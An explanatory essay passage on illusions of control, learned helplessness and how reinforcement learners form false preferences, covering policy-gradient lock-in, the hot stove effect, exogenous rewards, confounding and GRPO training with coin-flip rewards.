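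Matute's instructions may have changed more than how often people responded, because people who are trying to investigate something probably also think differently about the evidence. Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo (2013), in a later paper also called *Illusion of Control*, propose that wanting an outcome makes people act more often, and that frequent action then distorts their judgement of contingency. They offer this in response to a related objection, that people who want an outcome claim credit for it to protect their self-esteem. In line with their proposal, *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* describes experiments with zero contingency in which a supposed cause seemed more effective the more often it occurred, especially when the outcome was also common.

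People can also form false impressions of control by paying close attention to the evidence. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) asked 48 adults to move a hidden hand in a circle while watching a dot on a screen. On half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and on the rest the computer replayed a movement from an earlier trial. People claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and on 36% of those where they did not.

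Participants were more likely to claim control falsely when the replayed movement happened to match their own. Yon and colleagues compared a model in which only these chance matches produced false claims with one that added a general tendency to claim control. The first explained 66.5% of the differences between people in their bias toward claiming control, and adding the second raised this only to 66.9%. However, when they simulated answers from another model fitted to the same data, the matches reproduced only about a third of the average bias. Chance matches can therefore create an illusion of control, but may not account for all of it.

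### Shocks that one animal can stop

Seligman and Maier (1967) studied an opposite reaction to events beyond an animal's control, in which the animal stops trying to escape. They used a yoked design, where two animals receive shocks of the same strength, length and timing. One animal can end a shock for both of them by making a particular response. Nothing the other animal does affects the shocks.

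The experimenters then test each animal in a new place where it can escape, for example by jumping to safety. Dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks often failed to escape, unlike dogs that had been able to stop them. Seligman and Maier called this failure learned helplessness. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* lists later demonstrations in mice, rats, fish and people. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* explains that experiments with people have used loud tones or unsolvable problems instead of shocks. However, *Animal models of major depression* notes that some rodents are resilient to this effect.

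Seligman and Maier originally proposed that the animal correctly learns that nothing it does affects the shocks, then wrongly generalises this expectation to the new situation, where its actions do affect them.

In 2016 they largely reversed this explanation. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the newer view that prolonged shock itself causes the passivity and fear, by strongly activating serotonin-releasing neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a part of the brainstem. If the animal can stop the shocks, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect this and dampen the brainstem's response. On this view, passivity is the default reaction to prolonged shock, and an animal that can stop the shocks learns that it has control.

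Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the yoked experiment, so that behaviour cannot show which is right. An animal with no earlier shocks should escape normally, as should one that could end its shocks, but its yoked partner should not. The original explanation is that the partner has learned something that holds it back, while the revised one is that the animal with control has learned something that protects it. Evidence about the brain favours the revised explanation because it shows that control reduces one of the brain's responses to shock.

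Some descriptions of the revision treat the default as an expectation. *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, for example, describes people and animals as expecting to have no control until they detect some. The mechanism that Baratta and colleagues describe does not need such an expectation, so an animal could become passive without having learned anything about whether its actions matter.

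### Ritual or passivity?

The obvious difference between Ono's students and the yoked dogs is that points are pleasant and shocks are not. But people can also feel in control of something unpleasant. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study by Aeschleman and colleagues in which people tried either to keep the word "good" on a screen or to stop the word "bad" from appearing, although a clock controlled both words. People were most confident that they had found a way to control the word when it was "bad" and appeared only every six minutes or never. Aeschleman and colleagues concluded that people become superstitious more easily when trying to escape something unpleasant.

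Hori and Numata (2018), in *迷信行動は結果の正負極性よりも持続時間に影響される* ("Superstitious behaviour is affected more by duration than by whether the outcome is positive or negative"), noticed another difference. If a word appears for three seconds every six minutes, a person trying to avoid "bad" succeeds almost all the time, while a person trying to see "good" almost always fails. An experiment in 2014 by Hori, Numata and a colleague had separated the two explanations by making "good" disappear briefly instead. The 2018 study added the missing case, in which "bad" stayed on the screen and disappeared briefly. With a change every six minutes, the four cases came out like this:

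| Word | Brief change every six minutes | Share of time the person has what they want | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Appears | Under 1% | Lower |
| Good | Disappears | Over 99% | Higher |
| Bad | Appears | Over 99% | Higher |
| Bad | Disappears | Under 1% | Lower |

The same pattern appeared when the words never changed. The results depended on how much of the time people had what they wanted, not on whether the word was pleasant. Each group had only eight people, and the experimenters tested the last case at a different time from the others. Earlier attempts to replicate the advantage for unpleasant outcomes had also given mixed results.

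The people who felt most in control often did very little. In the 2014 experiments, 28 people rated their control at 5 or more out of 7, and 24 of them had pressed the key fewer than four times a minute. These people said afterwards that they had kept the word as they wanted it by not pressing. They had much the same problem as Matute's constant responders, but in reverse, because someone who hardly ever presses the key has little chance to discover that pressing makes no difference to the word. An observer might think such a person is helpless, although the person believes that not pressing is working.

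Experimenters have tested the effects of how often an outcome occurs, how often people act and, when outcomes are mild, whether they are pleasant. But they mostly measured how much control people felt they had, whereas the helplessness experiments measured later attempts to escape. The idea that the same factors decide whether an animal develops a ritual or gives up is therefore an inference. Lack of control alone does not seem to make people passive. Matute described her 1995 study of people facing uncontrollable outcomes as "further evidence for superstitions rather than helplessness".

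Skinner's loop might lead us to expect the yoked dogs to develop rituals. The end of a shock is a relief, and it always follows something the dog was doing, so it should strengthen that movement, just as food was supposed to strengthen a pigeon's. But if prolonged shock makes animals passive, as the revised account of helplessness suggests, relief would have fewer movements to strengthen, and rituals might not develop. Experimenters could test this by varying the strength of inescapable shocks and recording both the rituals that develop during them and the animals' later attempts to escape.

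## A learner choosing between two options that pay the same

Pigeons and people bring habits and beliefs to an experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour the reward produced. The button program has no habits or beliefs. Suppose both of its buttons now give exactly one point every time, and the step size is 1. The only remaining randomness is in which button the program presses, and whether that creates a lasting preference depends on its learning rule.

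### The plain policy gradient

The program keeps a score for each button, and the gap between the scores determines how likely it is to press each one. If p is the probability of pressing left, a left press moves the gap 2(1 − p) towards left and a right press moves it 2p towards right. These moves cancel on average because both buttons give the same reward. The variance of a move is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 50% but only 0.04 when p is 99%. At 99%, another left press raises p only to 99.02%, while a right press, which happens about once in a hundred presses, lowers it to 93%. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, approximates the learner by a continuous random motion and finds that the noise shrinks in the same way.

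The program therefore favours one button for long periods, but never permanently. A gap that changes by zero on average, in steps of limited size, must either settle at some value or swing without limit in both directions. It can't settle, because the steps at any given gap have a nonzero size. The program will therefore come to press left almost every time, then right, and back again. When it presses one button 99% of the time, it is roughly as likely to return to 50% as to reach 99.99%. But the swings become very slow, since at 99.99% it presses the other button only once in 10,000 presses, and anyone who watched for a few thousand presses would think the habit was permanent.

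Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that the continuous version of the plain policy gradient is certain to settle on the best option, whatever the constant step size. Their proof assumes that no two options pay the same on average, so it does not apply to the two buttons.

Adding worse options can make the scores of two equal options rise on average. Suppose left and right each give one point, ten other buttons give nothing, and the program presses left 30% of the time, right 20% and the others 50% in total. Its average reward is 0.5. The average change in an option's score is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average, so left gains 0.15 per press and right gains 0.10. Even if left was ahead only by luck, its lead now tends to grow until the program rarely presses the worse buttons.

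Lattimore studies this situation with two good options whose rewards differ very slightly. He writes that the learner "picks a winner" between them at random unless the step size is very small. If there are also enough poor options, the learner can then stay with the slightly worse of the two good ones for a very long time. His simulations suggest that a single poor option is not enough to cause this.

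### Dividing by the probability

The natural policy gradient is a variant that divides the update by the probability of the chosen option. The chosen option's score rises by

(step × reward) / probability,

and the other score stays where it is. An option that the program presses one time in ten gets ten times the rise, which makes up for the rare sampling. Both scores then rise equally on average, so the average change in the gap is still zero.

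*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner using this rule would approach the best option exponentially fast if it could follow the exact average update. Under the plain gradient, its shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/t after t updates. But a real learner sees only the reward of the option it chose, so it can't compute the exact average update.

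From a 50:50 start, one left press raises left's score by 1/0.50 = 2, which takes the probability of pressing left to 88%. A second adds 1/0.88 = 1.14 and takes it to 96%, and a third takes it to 98%. The chance that the program presses left for ever is

0.50 × 0.88 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × … ≈ 0.41.

The factors approach 1 so quickly that the product stops falling. The same is true of right, so there is an 82% chance that the program never presses any button but the first one it tried. Here is the chance of an unbroken run of left presses under the two rules, both with a step size of 1:

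| Left presses in a row | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 44% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% |
| 10 | 17% | 41% |
| 100 | 5% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 41% |
| For ever | 0% | 41% |

In the remaining 18% of cases the program tries the other button, but it then usually keeps pressing that one instead. If it presses right when the probability of doing so is 12%, right's score rises by about 8.4, and the program then presses right 99.8% of the time. After any such switch, the chance that it never switches again is at least 82%, so it is certain to settle on one button eventually. It settles on each button in half of all runs.

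All of this can happen without a noisy reward. If a coin flip decides each payment, lock-in is slower because tails doesn't change the scores. The chance that the program never leaves its first button falls from 82% to 46%.

### How fast a learner commits

Mei and colleagues turn this difference into a general test. They suppose that the learner samples the same action forever, and measure how quickly the probability of doing anything else shrinks. If it shrinks like 1/t^κ, κ is the committal rate. The plain gradient has a rate of 1, while the natural gradient has an infinite rate because this probability shrinks exponentially.

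A learner can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action. In the button example, after t left presses under the plain gradient, the probability of pressing right is about 1/(2t). The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, so the learner will eventually press right. Under the natural gradient the sum is finite, so the learner may never press right. A low committal rate is not sufficient, though, because a program that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

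The same paper proves that the natural gradient can settle permanently on any action when all rewards are positive. Chung and colleagues had already proved that this kind of failure can happen with two options that give rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed negative baseline. If the baseline is −1, the worse option has an advantage of 0 − (−1) = 1, the same as a button that gives one point. With a step size of 1 and an even start, the program therefore has the same 41% chance of choosing the worse option for ever. Chung and colleagues also ran 100 simulations of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the worse option.

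Mei and colleagues also prove a trade-off for learners that commit equally fast to the best action and to some inferior one, and for which choosing the best action never counts against that action. Such a learner can be certain to reach the best action or have a chance of settling faster than 1/t, but not both. They suggest that this is why practitioners often have to try several random seeds with popular methods such as PPO, which derive from the natural gradient. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because their theory assumes rewards without noise and PPO is not the pure natural gradient.

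### Learners that estimate what each option is worth

Many learners don't adjust probabilities directly. They estimate the value of each option and favour the option with the higher estimate. After each reward, such a learner moves the chosen option's estimate by

step × (reward − estimate).

Suppose each button gives its reward by coin flip, so that each is worth 0.5. If the step is one divided by the number of times the program has pressed that button, the estimate is the button's average reward so far. The typical error from chance shrinks toward zero with more presses, from 0.05 after 100 to 0.005 after 10,000.

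With a constant step of 0.1, the latest reward always counts for a tenth of the estimate. The estimate therefore continues to vary around 0.5, with a typical error of 0.11 however long the training lasts, and the program keeps forming new preferences. These are temporary, because a reward loses a tenth of its remaining weight each time the program presses the same button again. After 20 more presses, only 12% of the weight is left. Although its preferences never settle, the program can adapt if the payoffs change.

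All of this assumes that the program keeps pressing both buttons. Suppose instead it tries each button once, then always presses the one with the higher average. Half of the time, one of the first two flips is heads and the other is tails. The button that gave tails then has an average of 0, and the program never presses it again, because the other button's average includes a heads and so always stays above 0. The program's estimate for the button it keeps pressing starts too high, at 1, and gradually falls to the correct 0.5, while its estimate for the abandoned button stays at 0.

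This is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, trace it to learners' tendency to repeat actions that have succeeded. A learner keeps choosing an option it overestimates, so further results correct the estimate, but it stops choosing an option it underestimates, so that error remains.

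Unlike the button program's leanings, these errors do not cancel out over many learners. If this learner abandons an option for good, its estimate of that option is always at or below the true value, because otherwise it would eventually have gone back. The average estimate is therefore too low.

Denrell and March use the effect to offer another explanation of why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. If left always pays 0.5 and right pays by coin flip, the two can be worth the same on average. But if a program chooses by the average reward it has received from each, right's average will sooner or later fall below 0.5, and from then on the program will press only left. It seems to prefer safety, although its rule doesn't refer to risk.

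Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that choose a disappointing option less often without giving it up altogether. Suppose the first press of left came up heads and the first press of right came up tails, and the program then presses right only 5 times in its next 100 presses. On average, its estimate for left will be 0.51, close to the truth, but its estimate for right will still be only 0.42.

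### A useful action that became rarer

A learner can also neglect an option that has never failed. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models to play text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest on 80% of attempts, except in 5% of cases, where the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. After two failures with the key, the chance that it is useless rises to 57%. With one attempt left, the hammer therefore wins 57% of the time and the key only 35%.

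The models first learned from 9 million games by a scripted player, and the experimenters controlled how often those games showed a timely switch to the other tool. The experimenters then trained the models further with a reward for solving the puzzle. When the games had shown the switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 training runs learned it. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs learned it, and the reward training cut the models' small initial probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

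Switching was the better choice here, so the payoffs were not equal, and the reward did depend on the action. As in the hot stove effect, evidence was missing, because the models hardly ever tried the hammer at the right moment. Training therefore mostly rewarded the key, which usually works.

The models could still learn to switch. They learned from groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and could learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switched and won. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues expected it to include about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with about 80. When they gave models at the 1-in-232 level four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. Models also learned it in 21 of 30 cases where training continued from a failed run.

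The models had at most 85 million parameters and the puzzles were artificial, so the figure of 35 may not apply in other settings. Still, the experiment shows that an action can become rarer during training and recover later.

### What the remedies cost

If both buttons always give one point, a baseline of 1 prevents any false preference. If each button gives one point or nothing with equal probability, a baseline of 0.5 leaves some noise. But the leading button's score then moves both up and down, even under the natural gradient, so the program will eventually try the other button again.

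However, it may take a very long time. If the program presses right when the probability of doing so is 1% and gets tails, right's score falls by 0.5/0.01 = 50. Left's score moves randomly up or down by only about 0.5 per press, so it takes on the order of 10,000 presses to move that far back.

Mei, Szepesvári and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that the natural gradient reaches the best option with certainty if the learner subtracts the policy's average reward and controls its step size. The variance of the updates stays unbounded even with the baseline, so they conclude that the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. For noisy rewards, they make the step proportional to the difference between the chosen option's true average reward and the policy's. For two equal options that difference is zero, so the learner would never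 change its policy. Setting the step this way would require the learner to know the true averages in advance.

Choosing the baseline with the least variance can cause a learner to lock on to a worse option. Chung and colleagues give an example with three options that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The least-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, in which case choosing the second option makes the learner more likely to choose it again, and the learner may lock on to it. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has more variance but always leads to the best option. Setting such a baseline requires knowing the payoffs, and if the two best options pay the same, no baseline can fall between them.

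Another remedy is to keep trying every option. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient then finds a unique best option with any bounded baseline, as long as the learner corrects for the extra sampling and does not reduce it too quickly. If the program gives each button at least 5% of its presses, it can still form a false preference between equal buttons, but it keeps collecting evidence that could reverse it. However, when one button gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, the program cannot average more than 0.95 while it explores at that rate. A bonus for keeping choices spread out also stops the learner from settling fully on the best option.

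One can also train several copies and keep the best, which Mei and colleagues recommend for fast learners that sometimes fail. If each copy had a 41% chance of locking on to a worse option, all five copies would fail only about 1% of the time, but this would take five times the training. Restarting can do harm when an action is rare. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues split the same amount of training into eight restarts, the switch emerged in 3 of 10 cases instead of 9, because each restart threw away earlier progress.

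Smaller steps give the program more time to try both buttons. With a step of 0.1 instead of 1, the chance that a program using the natural gradient only ever presses the first button it tries falls from 82% to about 0.5%. The program still ends up pressing only one button eventually, because at any point there is at least a 0.2% chance that it will never again press the less likely one.

Under the plain gradient, smaller steps protect against settling on the worse option but slow learning. Lattimore's guarantee requires a step proportional to the square of the difference between the two best options, and his bound on the reward lost during learning grows as the step shrinks. If the difference is ten times smaller, the step must be a hundred times smaller and the bound is a hundred times larger. In the puzzle experiments, runs with lower learning rates also needed two to three times as many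 successful groups to learn the switch.

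## Rewards that are partly set by the environment

A mobile network operator can adjust the signal strength at which phones switch to another frequency band. A good setting leaves fewer users with slow connections. But news and traffic accidents also change how many people use the network, and the weather affects how much data it can carry. If a program chooses the setting and its reward is minus the number of users with slow connections, much of that reward has nothing to do with its choices. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, started from this problem and worked out when a learner can subtract the part of the reward it cannot influence and still find the best policy.

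### Splitting the state and the reward

They treat the problem as a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Here the state has two parts. The exogenous part, x, depends only on its own previous value. The controllable part, e, can depend on everything, including the action a:

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a).

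The reward must also be the sum of an exogenous part u and a controllable part c:

r = u(x) + c(e, x, a).

The value of a state is the highest expected total reward that the agent can still earn from it. Under these conditions, the value splits in the same way:

V(e, x) = U(x) + C(e, x).

U is the expected total of the exogenous rewards, and C is the best achievable total of the controllable ones. A policy that is best for the controllable rewards alone is also best for the full reward. The argument works backwards from the last step. With one step left, the agent picks the action that maximises u(x) + c(e, x, a), and u(x) does not affect the choice because it is the same for every action. With two steps left, the exogenous reward at the next step does not affect the choice either, because no action changes the probabilities of x′. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

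If the agent's actions do affect x, subtracting u can remove something the agent should work for. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, treat the net flow of water into a reservoir as exogenous. They note that this flow includes evaporation, which depends on the surface area of the water. In a reservoir with sloping sides, releasing water shrinks the surface and so reduces evaporation. If the operator subtracted evaporation losses from the reward as though they were exogenous, the learner would have no reason to reduce them.

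Subtracting the part of the reward that the agent cannot control works only if that part is added to the rest. A battery owner earns the price of electricity times the amount she sells. She cannot influence the price, but it multiplies her action, so the whole product belongs in c and there may be nothing useful to subtract. If she rewarded a learner only for the amount sold, it would sell as readily at 5 cents as at 30.

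The theorem also assumes a fixed number of steps. If bad weather takes away a point per step and the agent can end the run early, it can lose fewer points by stopping. Removing the weather's effect from the reward would then change which policy is best.

### Why the learner still needs to see the weather

A learner can do without the exogenous reward and still need the exogenous state. Suppose a shopkeeper can put either umbrellas or ice cream by the door. Her takings are a basic amount that depends on the weather plus whatever the display adds:

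| | Umbrellas by the door | Ice cream by the door |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 50 + 20 | 50 + 5 |
| Sun | 150 + 5 | 150 + 20 |

Subtracting the basic 50 or 150 doesn't change which display is best in either kind of weather. But if rain and sun are equally common and she cannot see which it is, either display adds only 12.5 on average, instead of the 20 she could earn by matching the display to the weather.

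Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* that filtering out the exogenous process can produce worse policies for this reason, and they count the 2018 work among the methods that do this. However, all the learners in the 2018 experiments saw the full state, and only their rewards differed.

### What the uncontrollable part costs

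Leaving the exogenous reward in does not change the best policy, but it can make that policy much harder to find. Suppose the average rewards of two actions differ by 0.1, and the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries each action n times and compares the averages. The usual formula for the number of trials is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / d²,

where σ is the standard deviation and d is the gap. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The learner needs about 1,570 trials per action.

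If the weather causes 90% of the variance and the learner can subtract its effect, σ² falls from 1 to 0.1 and the learner needs only about 157 trials. If the learner instead fixes a baseline before acting, it can remove only the part of the weather's effect that it can predict.

Dietterich and colleagues prove a similar rule for estimating how good a single policy is. The number of trials that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to the variance of the return.

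Subtracting the exogenous reward can also slow learning. The variance of the total reward is the sum of the two parts' variances plus twice their covariance. If each part has a variance of 1 and the covariance is −0.8, the parts tend to offset each other and the total has a variance of only 0.4. Removing the exogenous part raises this to 1, so the learner needs two and a half times as many trials. Removal helps only when the variance of the exogenous return is greater than −2 times the covariance.

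### Finding the part to remove

Sometimes an engineer can list the exogenous variables. In other cases, each measurement mixes controllable and uncontrollable influences, and the learner has to separate them. Dietterich and colleagues first train the learner on the full reward while recording states, actions and rewards. Their algorithms then search for combinations of the measurements whose next values, given their current values, have little correlation with the action or the rest of the state.

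The Global algorithm looks for the largest such set all at once. It first tests whether the whole state could be exogenous, then tries sets with one dimension fewer each time until one passes. The faster Stepwise algorithm adds one combination at a time. A regression then predicts the reward from the exogenous state, and the learner trains on the part of the reward that the regression doesn't predict.

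A poor regression does not change the best policy if the variables really are exogenous, because subtracting any function of them changes every policy's expected total by the same amount. Mistaking a controllable variable for an exogenous one is more serious. This could happen if the actions in the recorded data varied too little to reveal their effect on the variable, or if the effect was not linear, since the algorithms test for linear relationships. The 2018 paper left open how best to explore while collecting this data.

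The experiments used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. For the mobile network, Dietterich and colleagues built a simulator from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. Learners trained on the reduced reward settled on a policy after 165 steps. By then the learner trained on the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement and needed another 90 steps to make the rest.

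The gain was also large in a simple route-planning task. For taking a road, the agent received one divided by the road's travel time, plus the current level of traffic. A travel time of 3 contributed 0.33 to the reward, while the traffic term had a long-run standard deviation of about 2.3. In a third task, which mixed 15 exogenous and 15 controllable variables, both algorithms again helped considerably, although Q-learning would have needed to run much longer to find the best policy.

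They also built a case in which subtraction should slow learning, and a learner given the true controllable reward did learn more slowly than one given the full reward. But learners using the two algorithms kept up with the full-reward learner, apparently because the algorithms had found exogenous variation that the researchers had not noticed. Apart from the network simulator, these were small artificial problems, and most had the linear structure that the algorithms are designed to find.

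### Learning without exploring

In the hot stove effect, a learner that abandons an option gets no more evidence about it. An agent can avoid this problem if it knows how its own actions work and is uncertain only about the environment. For example, a trader who is too small to move the market can use the day's prices to calculate what she would have earned from any other sequence of trades. She can also compare two strategies on the same day's prices, which cancels out any gain or loss they share.

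Two papers from 2026 use this idea, and their main methods are nearly the same. The learner counts the transitions between exogenous states, computes the best plan as if the observed frequencies were exact, and follows it. It never tries an action just to learn about it, because the learner gets the same information whatever it does. Liang and colleagues call the method predict-then-optimise (PTO), and Maran and colleagues call theirs exogenous-aware value iteration (ExAVI).

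Both papers measure performance by regret, the total expected reward that a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. The table gives the leading term of each guaranteed upper bound on regret, without constants and logarithmic factors. Learning runs for K episodes of H steps, with X exogenous states, C controllable states and A actions. UCBVI is a standard method that favours actions it has rarely tried. ExAQ, by Maran and colleagues, is a version of Q-learning that uses the known effects of actions.

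| Method | Leading term of the limit on regret |
|---|---|
| UCBVI | H² · √(X · C · A · K) |
| PTO | H² · X · √K |
| ExAVI | H² · √(X · K) |
| Standard Q-learning with exploration | √(H⁵ · X · C · A · K) |
| ExAQ | √(H⁵ · X · K) |

All of these grow with the square root of K, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. The methods that use the exogenous structure avoid the factor √(C · A). Maran and colleagues also prove that every method has regret of at least order √(X · K) on some problem of this kind.

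In one test, an agent had to sell up to 100 shares by the end of a day. It could hold any of 101 quantities and choose any of 101 targets for the next step, while the price took one of 1,000 values. The factor √(C · A) is therefore 101. Standard Q-learning updates one combination of holding, price and action at a time, while ExAQ updates all 10,201 combinations of holding and action for the price just observed. ExAQ approached its final performance within 10 to 100 episodes, while standard Q-learning improved slowly. PPO could reach a similar return but was unstable.

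The other main test was a taxi game in which traffic randomly blocked three points on a grid. ExAVI found the best policy within the first few episodes, while UCBVI took thousands. These comparisons somewhat favour the new methods, because the taxi and the trader start out knowing how their own controls work, which the standard learners have to learn. The results therefore measure the value of both that knowledge and separating out the exogenous part.

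In a more closely matched comparison, Liang and colleagues found that PTO had lower regret on a small artificial problem than a version of itself with added exploration. They also developed a method for continuous quantities, such as the charge in a battery, that estimates values at a few chosen levels and interpolates between them. In a test with changing electricity prices, this method also did better than a version that explored. However, if interpolation cannot represent the true values, the guarantee allows a loss that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

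The methods must also observe the exogenous state and know how actions affect the controllable part. Maran and colleagues suggest that a learner could estimate those effects as it goes. But Liang and colleagues prove that if either the rewards or the effects of actions are unknown, any learner that never explores will, in some problems, keep losing reward at a constant rate. A learner that has to estimate the effects would therefore need to explore, at least in those problems.

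### When a hidden cause affects both action and reward

Noise from the environment averages out with enough trials, but error from unmeasured confounding does not. Many learners train on records of someone else's decisions because trying out actions on real roads or patients is slow or dangerous. The person who made those decisions may have reacted to something the records leave out. If it also affected the outcome, it is an unmeasured confounder. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give the example of road or weather conditions that influence both a driver's braking and the chance of an accident.

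Here are some invented numbers for 10,000 moments on the road. Braking halves the risk of an accident on ice and on dry roads alike, but the driver brakes much more often on ice:

| | Moments | Accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, braked | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |
| Ice, did not brake | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Dry, braked | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Dry, did not brake | 7,200 | 144 | 2% |
| All, braked | 2,600 | 188 | 7.2% |
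| All, did not brake | 7,400 | 184 | 2.5% |

If the records do not mention ice, a learner has only the last two rows, and braking appears to make an accident almost three times as likely. Ten million records would give the same two percentages with smaller margins of error, so the learner would become more certain of this wrong conclusion.

The ice is exogenous, since braking does not cause it. If the learner had braked at random, ice would have been equally common with and without braking, and would have added only noise. The accident rate would have been 2.8% with braking and 5.6% without. The contingency between braking and accidents is therefore −2.8 percentage points under random braking, but +4.7 in the driver's records.

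Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created this problem in the video game Pong. A skilled program that saw the whole screen produced the training data, while the learner could not see the opponent. The skilled program tended to hit the ball toward the centre only when its opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the data than they were.

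Li and colleagues ran similar tests in 12 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the skilled program scores 1. A standard deep Q-learning program trained on the confounded data averaged 0.10. Another copy, which played the masked games itself and so had no confounded data, averaged only 0.13. They report that this copy usually began to improve after about three million steps. Most of the failure therefore seems to come from the difficulty of learning in only a million steps with part of the screen hidden.

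Their own method averaged 1.04. For the action in the record, it learns from the observed reward as usual. For every other action, it assumes the worst possible reward and the worst next state. This gives a lower bound on each action's value that holds whatever the hidden cause is.

The action with the highest guaranteed minimum is not always the best one. In the braking example, suppose the learner gets one point for avoiding an accident and none for having one. The driver braked and avoided an accident in 2,412 of the 10,000 moments, so the guaranteed minimum for braking is 0.24. The minimum for not braking is 0.72, because the driver chose not to brake far more often. A learner that compared these minimums would choose not to brake, although always braking would earn 0.97 on average and never braking would earn 0.94.

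More data of the same kind does not solve the problem, even if it comes from a skilled decision-maker, as *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) also points out. The learner needs a different kind of information, such as a proxy, which is a recorded variable that gives some indication of the hidden cause. In the case of ice, the proxy could be air temperature. In simulations in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a standard learner did worse as the confounding grew stronger, while one that used even a noisy proxy continued to do well.

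Another possibility is to use an instrument, which is something that changes the action, is unrelated to the hidden cause, and affects the outcome only through the action. For example, if a manufacturer fitted a more sensitive brake pedal to randomly chosen cars, a difference in accidents between those cars and the rest would reflect the braking and not the ice.

Liao and colleagues combine such clues from several sets of records when no single set is enough. Their method assumes that certain causal relationships stay the same from one place to another, and they have tested it only in numerical experiments. If the assumption holds, more data helps again. In their simplest setting, the guaranteed limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records.

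## Language models trained on coin-flip rewards

A language model writes a response one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens. Each token is an action, so a 300-token solution takes 300 actions. To train a model in mathematics, engineers give it a problem and use a verifier to compare its final answer with the known one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual reward scheme, in which a match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

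In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the verifier with a coin flip. One model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other researchers soon questioned whether the model had become better at mathematics.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Shao and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as an alternative to PPO that uses fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, which serves as a baseline. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves memory but often requires many more responses per problem, because a response's advantage depends entirely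 on how its reward compares with the others.

After the model has written its group of responses and each has a reward R, GRPO calculates an advantage for each response:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every token in the response gets this same advantage. Suppose the problem is 17 × 6 and the model writes four responses, three of them correct. Here are the advantages under a verifier and under one possible set of coin flips:

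| Answer | Verifier's reward | Advantage | Coin-flip reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 102 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 102 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 96 | 0 | −1.73 | 1 | +1 |

The verifier's rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so GRPO pushes the wrong response down three times as hard as it pushes each correct one up. The coin's rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. With these rewards, GRPO makes the wrong response more likely and two of the correct ones less likely.

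Four coin flips, one for each response in a group, can land in 16 ways. In two of these, all four responses get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. Over all 16, the average advantage of each response is zero. Shao and colleagues point out that when most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so rewarding mostly correct responses does not by itself explain how random rewards could help.

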